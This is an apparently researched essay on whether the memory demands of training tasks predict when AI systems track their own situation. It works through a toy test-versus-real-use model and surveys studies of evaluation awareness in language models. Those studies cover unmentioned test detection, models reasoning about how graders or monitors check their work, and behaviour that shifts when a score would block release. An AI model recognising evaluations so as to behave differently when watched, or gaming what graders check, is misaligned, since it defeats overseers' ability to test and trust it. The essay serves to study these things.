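An agent that learns from reward can ignore anything irrelevant to its choices, such as the flashing lamp in the T-maze. Its memory should therefore contain the relevant part of the belief state but may leave out the rest.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts (2022) studied recurrent networks trained to estimate the value of each action. As training progressed, the networks' internal states shared more information with the correct beliefs about variables that matter for acting well and less with beliefs about irrelevant variables, even though the networks had not been told which variables were relevant.

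Agents whose internal states shared more information with the beliefs also earned more reward. We would expect this if the agents used the beliefs, but it doesn't prove that they did, since better training could improve both their memory and their choice of actions. Estimating values can also require more memory than choosing actions, as in the T-maze, so networks trained to estimate values may keep information that they don't need for choosing actions.

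*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) found internal maps in recurrent networks trained to reach a given location in a building while sensing only their own movement. The agents succeeded about 95 percent of the time in buildings they had never visited. They followed walls, detected collisions and took shortcuts, and their memory drew on about 1,000 past steps.

The agents' memories contained maps of their surroundings, although the networks were not designed for mapping or rewarded for it. An agent that cannot see its surroundings can learn where the walls are only by combining its past movements and collisions, so it must build such a map from memory. The maps were selective and depended on the task, which fits the idea that agents trained by reward keep what helps them act and discard much of the rest.

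### A good belief can be a poor input

Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, found that an agent doesn't always perform better when its memory records its belief more accurately, even though a complete belief is sufficient for optimal action. They calculated a belief as a weighted set of guesses about the hidden state, compressed it with an encoder, and trained an agent to act on the result, rather than looking for beliefs inside trained agents. This let them change the encoding while keeping the belief and the training method the same.

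Some encoders were pretrained to reconstruct the whole belief and others to predict something relevant to the task. In one task, five disaster survivors send out radio signals. When the agent had to visit all five, pretraining on reconstruction took one type of encoder from poor results to almost perfect success. When the agent had to pick out the survivor with the faintest or least precise signal, this pretraining helped little, because the agent had to compare groups of guesses.

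In another task, the agent has to name a hidden whole number from 1 to 50 exactly. Each observation is a nearby number with the same parity (odd or even). The same type of encoder succeeded 22 percent of the time when it learned from reward alone, 62 percent after training for reconstruction, and 87 percent after training to predict the probability of each number.

The measure of reconstruction error may explain part of this gap, because it depends on how far probability has to move to turn the reconstructed belief into the original. Shifting every guess by one adds little error by this measure, but it turns odd numbers into even ones and makes every answer wrong. The R² of a probe has a similar weakness. It averages over all the variation in a belief, so it can be high even when a small error affects the part of the belief that determines the choice of action.

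An encoder trained to give a single best guess can also discard information about uncertainty, which agents need when they have to search for a target. The study covers eight tasks and one learning method, so other methods might make better use of the same encodings.

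## Can memory demand predict when a system will track its own situation?

Some hidden facts concern the agent itself. An AI system working on a company's files may be in real use or in a replica that developers built to test it, and the screen may look the same in both cases. If the best action depends on which case it is in, and the evidence arrives a little at a time, the system can do well only by keeping some estimate of which it is, much as an agent in the T-maze has to remember the sign. This suggests that training will produce systems that track their own situation when the training tasks require it.

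### A toy case

Suppose a system is either in a test or in real use, with equal probability, and the situation stays the same throughout. The system receives a series of independent cues, each pointing to the true situation 60 percent of the time. After the last cue has gone, it chooses between an action that earns a point in a test and one that earns a point in real use. The best policy is to follow the majority of the cues.

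| Cues | Memory states needed | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 4 | 68% |
| 9 | 6 | 73% |
| 25 | 14 | 85% |

Whether the system is being tested is a single bit of information, but working it out from the cues takes more than one bit of memory. With 25 cues, the system has to count the cues that point to a test, and it can stop at 13, which is a majority. Counting from 0 to 13 requires 14 memory states, or 3.8 bits. Hellman and Cover's bound implies that a system with one bit of memory would do no better than one that used only the latest cue, even if the cues never ended.

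Developers usually intend the same action to earn the point in both situations, since a correct answer to a maths problem is correct whether or not the problem is part of a test. If it does, the control demand is zero.

A system that learns to predict the cues still gains by tracking the situation. If it ignores the past, each cue is like a fair coin flip and carries 1 bit of surprise, whereas if it knew the situation, each cue would carry 0.971 bits on average. The difference of 0.029 bits per cue adds up to 29 bits over 1,000 cues, and a system that has to work out the situation from the cues loses at most 1 of those bits.

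So the forecast depends on the kind of training as well as the environment. Language models go through both kinds, first learning to predict text and later learning from rewards.

### When the forecast holds

Let q be the probability of a test before any cues arrive. Suppose the first action is better by g₁ points in a test, and the second is better by g₂ points in real use. Each cue changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. After k more cues for "test" than for "real use", the first action is therefore better when

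1.5ᵏ × q / (1 − q) > g₂ / g₁

If no series of cues can move the odds across this threshold, the same action is always best and the system doesn't need to remember any cues.

Even when the cues can cross the threshold, tracking may be worth very little. Suppose only one episode in 100 is a test and the two gains are equal. The first action becomes better only when k is at least 12, which happens in about 7 percent of tests with 25 cues. A system that always assumes real use is right 99 percent of the time, and one that tracks the cues perfectly is right 99.05 percent of the time. Training would have to pick up an improvement in one choice out of 2,000. But if choosing correctly in a test were worth 99 times as much, the threshold would be the same as in the original toy case. Forecasting therefore requires estimating both the control demand and the reward a system loses without memory.

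For control demand to require tracking, several things have to be true:

- the hidden fact varies between training episodes, and the best action varies with it
- the cues together are strong enough to change which action is best
- the fact lasts long enough for old cues to matter to later choices
- the evidence is out of view when the system acts, and nothing in its surroundings records it

When they are, a system must carry information about its situation to succeed. This follows from the argument that Yamin and colleagues applied to agents at a fork.

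If a system receives rewards only during training, every rewarded episode is a training episode, so the rewards create no demand to track whether it is in training or real use. Grading does vary from task to task, and a system that can work out what the grader checks may earn more reward. The argument therefore predicts attention to grading more directly than it predicts the ability to tell tests from real use.

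The argument also predicts much less than full situational awareness, which, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), requires a model to know facts about itself and act on them. In the toy case, renaming the two situations "rain" and "sun" would not change the mathematics. The system needs internal states that correspond to the two situations, but no concept of a test or of itself. Baltieri and colleagues suggest that researchers looking for a trained network's beliefs about its environment could also look for its beliefs about itself and its interaction with that environment. Finding those would be stronger evidence of situational awareness than finding a count of cues.

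### Where a system can keep the estimate

A system can keep information about its situation in its weights, in its current context or recurrent state, or in external notes. Each is subject to different demands.

A network's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, so they can store what is true across episodes, such as how reliable the cues are, but not which situation the present episode belongs to. Measures of memory demand leave out the knowledge in the weights because the system doesn't have to carry it from one step to the next. Any regularity that improves predictions or rewards during training can end up in the weights, including facts about the system itself. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* describes an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023) in which models passed a test after training only on a description of it, without seeing any examples.

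The distinction is less clear for a system that keeps learning during use. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating an agent's weights as its internal state and its learning rule as the way it updates that state. On this view, the weights are also a memory, and a system could store its count of the cues in them.

Memory demand within an episode acts on the context or recurrent state, which lasts for one episode. A recurrent network has to condense the cues as they arrive, but a transformer can keep them in its context window and count them only when it has to choose. Brodjian and colleagues' networks could likewise keep the list of moves in context.

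Notes help when the situation lasts longer than the context. Suppose the 25 cues arrive in five sessions of five, and the system's context is cleared after each session. Without notes, the system can use only the last five cues, so it chooses correctly 68 percent of the time. If it writes down "test" or "real use" after each session and follows the majority of its notes, it is right 81 percent of the time. If it instead records how many cues pointed each way, it reaches the full 85 percent. Between sessions, the system's estimate of its situation exists only in the notes, so examining the network would not reveal it.

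### Recognising a test from a single prompt

Most of the evidence about language models concerns evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. An early benchmark of situational awareness, by Laine and colleagues (2024), has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* describes its tests as based on answering questions and following instructions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that Needham and colleagues (2025) showed that leading models can distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts that resemble ordinary use.

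A model can do well on tasks like these by combining knowledge in its weights with the text it is given. Success shows that the model has learned what tests look like, but not that it would keep an estimate of its situation as cues appeared and disappeared.

Heidari and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness inside six open models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt suggested a real user and the other an evaluator. They tested whether the probe could separate real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer of every model, it ranked a random conversation as more like real use than a random benchmark question more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The conversations and benchmark questions also differed in topic, style and length, so the probe may have been picking up only those differences. This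 is less likely because the prompts within each of the 16 pairs matched in these respects.

The probe also worked on two base models, which were trained only to predict text. This fits the version of the toy case in which control demand is zero but prediction still benefits from tracking. The text that follows an exam question usually differs from the text that follows a casual request, so a model can predict better by distinguishing the two kinds of prompt.

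A model that contains this information may not mention it. Heidari and colleagues used another language model to rate how much awareness of being tested each response showed, and at least 93.9 percent of every model's responses showed none. The probe's reading of a prompt was only weakly related to whether the response showed awareness, and for most models a random direction in the activations was related at least as strongly. Yet pushing the activations towards the "evaluation" side made three of the four models tested mention evaluation more often.

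A model's behaviour can also depend on its situation when its reasoning doesn't mention that situation. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program expects) more often in contexts that resembled tests. When the models' reasoning contained no detectable mention of testing, the difference was still 7 percentage points in the main model and 65 in a smaller one. Training made the desired action depend on the situation, as in the toy case, but Montoya and colleagues studied whether such behaviour can go unmentioned, not how much memory it requires.

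In real models, tracking their own situation may have only a small effect on behaviour. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a safety report published with the model) that the model's internal states largely seem able to distinguish tests from real use, and that it mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

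### Size and evaluation awareness

Larger models may recognise tests differently from smaller ones. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied six models with between one and about 14 billion parameters. The smaller models relied on the format of the prompt, while the larger ones often used reasoning to conclude that they were being tested. Such reasoning may combine several weak clues, as the toy case requires, although a single prompt contains all the clues at once.

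Researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness grows steadily with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and argued that evaluation awareness follows a power law. It left out the Qwen models, whose results the researchers considered anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no simple rule that held across model families. In the two families it describes in most detail, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the layer where a probe worked best shifted from late to early in the network as model size increased.

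Any effect of model size is a problem for the forecast, because memory demand is a property of the task. If a small and a large model learn from the same tasks, demand can't explain why only one of them recognises tests. It could explain why recognising tests would benefit both, while their capacity determined which of them could do it.

### How awareness changes during training

Training by reward should increase a system's attention to its situation if the rewards depend on it. One way to check this is to test the same model at successive stages of training. Heidari and colleagues did so for two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers released versions from each stage. This table shows how often the models' responses gave any sign of evaluation awareness:

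| Latest training stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Imitating example responses | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse responses | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Training for reasoning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The largest relative increase came when the models learned to imitate examples. The probe's accuracy also rose at that stage and then levelled off.

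Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, found a likely reason for the increase in the model's mentions of tests during training. Among example responses to 6,735 safety-related prompts, 21 percent explicitly raised the possibility of a test. A model that imitates these examples will learn to mention tests whether or not doing so helps with any task. This increase is therefore weak evidence that memory demand, or any other demand, produces situational awareness.

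Bharadwaj and Kirk tested the models on 444 safety prompts, with eight responses to each. The models mentioned testing much less often after they were trained on pairs of responses. The data for that stage contained fewer such mentions, which appeared in 8 percent of the preferred responses. Heidari and colleagues found no such fall in the larger model. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so either result may depend on how the researchers measured awareness.

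In the last stage, the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that mentions of testing rose by about half on average over this stage. They couldn't trace the cause because the developers had not released the model's responses from this training.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found a larger increase in a study at OpenAI. During part of the reward training of the company's o3 model, the share of alignment tests in which its reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training aimed to improve capabilities and included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the model never mentioned an alignment test, but its reasoning increasingly discussed how someone might grade or monitor its work. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, since it also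 occurred on a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that models use ideas such as "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably. We would expect this if the memory demand concerns grading, because a model whose rewards depend on what the grader checks has little reason to separate the two.

The same study has some evidence that incentives matter. In one test, the prompt states that the model is being evaluated. In the first version, a high score would prevent the model's release, and in the second, a low score would. As training went on, signs of evaluation awareness increased significantly only in the first version. The second version resembles the toy case with one best action, because a high score serves both the goal of doing the task well and the goal of being released. But the researchers varied the incentive during testing, not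 training. And since the prompt states the situation, the model can identify it without memory.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about grading or monitoring in only about 0.03 percent of the ChatGPT responses they sampled from real use. None of those responses showed awareness that the model was in real use. A system that tracked its situation as the toy case requires would have one internal state for real use and another for tests, but its reasoning might not mention either.

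### Cues spread over a long task

The tests most similar to the toy case have many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 real programming tasks from inside the company. The researchers kept the earlier part of each conversation and let the model continue from there. Another language model produced the results of the model's actions, and any unrealistic detail in them was a cue that the situation wasn't real.

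GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of these runs, compared with 2.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76 percent in the original conversations, but several models produced those, so it's unclear how much of the difference was due to the simulation. The simulation seems to have been fairly convincing. In a separate check, a judge trying to pick the real continuation from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent.

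Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found much higher rates in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. At the second-highest reasoning setting, references to being tested appeared in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 41.1 percent of runs, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. The model may have worked out its situation from the transcript as it reasoned, or longer reasoning may have created more opportunities for such references.

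Neither set of results shows that the model kept a running estimate of its situation. One implausible detail may be enough to reveal a simulation, and a language model can usually look back at earlier details in its context. To test whether a model accumulates evidence, researchers would need to give it many weak cues that it can no longer access when it acts.

### Demand without tracking, and tracking without demand

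An environment's memory demand is the least a system must remember to succeed there, but a system may remember more. Some of the networks trained on CartPole, for example, used past observations that the task hardly required. A system may therefore have situational awareness even when its environment doesn't demand it.

A system can acquire this knowledge by learning to predict text, before any task requires it. Heidari and colleagues' results on base models suggest that some of it is present at that stage. Later training by reward may then only need to connect this knowledge to the model's choices, which could be much easier than building a memory from nothing. In that case, the control demand of the later tasks would help predict when a model acts on what it knows about its situation, but not when it first becomes able to recognise that situation.

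High demand doesn't guarantee tracking either, because training may not produce the memory that a task requires. The toy case is relatively easy to learn, since remembering five cues is better than remembering one. Suppose instead that there are only two cues, and a system can tell its situation only from whether they match, as in Allen and colleagues' Parity Check. Remembering the first cue gains the system nothing until it also learns to compare that cue with the second. Both tasks can demand memory, but training is likely to produce it sooner in the toy case.

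The prediction is therefore most reliable when a system is already known to succeed at a task that requires it to track its own situation. Before training, memory demand shows what the system would have to learn to succeed, but not whether it will.

### An experiment that would test the forecast

None of these studies varied how much memory the training tasks required and then measured whether the models tracked their situation. A small experiment could do this by training networks on four versions of the toy case. In every version, the network would see the same 25 cues, one at a time. The versions would differ in whether the best action depends on the situation and whether a display shows the final count of the cues when the network has to choose.

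| Best action | Count on display at the choice | Control demand |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the situation | No | 3.8 bits |
| Depends on the situation | Yes | 0 bits |
| Same in both situations | No | 0 bits |
| Same in both situations | Yes | 0 bits |

If memory demand drives tracking, networks trained by reward should carry an estimate of the situation mainly in the first version. The second version is the most important comparison because the situation still determines the best action and the network has to respond to it, but it doesn't have to remember any cues. A difference between these two versions would therefore show an effect of memory demand rather than of incentives.

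Recurrent networks would suit the experiment best because they have no window of past inputs to consult. Just before the display appears, researchers could use a probe to read the situation from each network's state. The probe could be right up to 85 percent of the time if the network kept a perfect count, but only up to 60 percent if it remembered just the last cue. Researchers should also test untrained networks, which may retain some recent cues by accident. To find out whether a network uses its estimate of the situation, they could replace its state with one from an episode in the other situation and check whether its action changes.

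Varying the number of cues would also test whether demand matters. If it does, networks trained with one, five, nine and 25 cues should carry progressively more evidence. Episodes within each version should all have the same length, because if test episodes tended to last longer, a network could recognise them by tracking elapsed time.

Other groups of networks could test the main objections. Networks that also learn to predict the cues should track the situation in all four versions, even those with no control demand. Another experiment could compare pretrained language models with new networks, first using realistic cues and then meaningless symbols. If pretraining supplies the necessary knowledge, its advantage should be larger with the realistic cues.

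Small differences between networks' scores could easily be due to chance. If a network's true success rate is 85 percent, its score on 64 independent episodes has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of memory in a family of grid worlds, accounts for this by saving each network at 21 points during training and replaying every saved version three more times with the weights fixed and new random seeds. Differences between replays of the same version can come only from the randomness of testing, so researchers can separate them from differences in what the networks learned.

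Even a clear result would apply only to the one hidden fact that the networks had learned to track. A further stage could move them to a new environment, where a different fact about their situation is hidden, and measure how soon they begin to track it. If networks from the first version learned faster than networks from the other three, having to track one hidden fact would have made them better at tracking their situation more generally.
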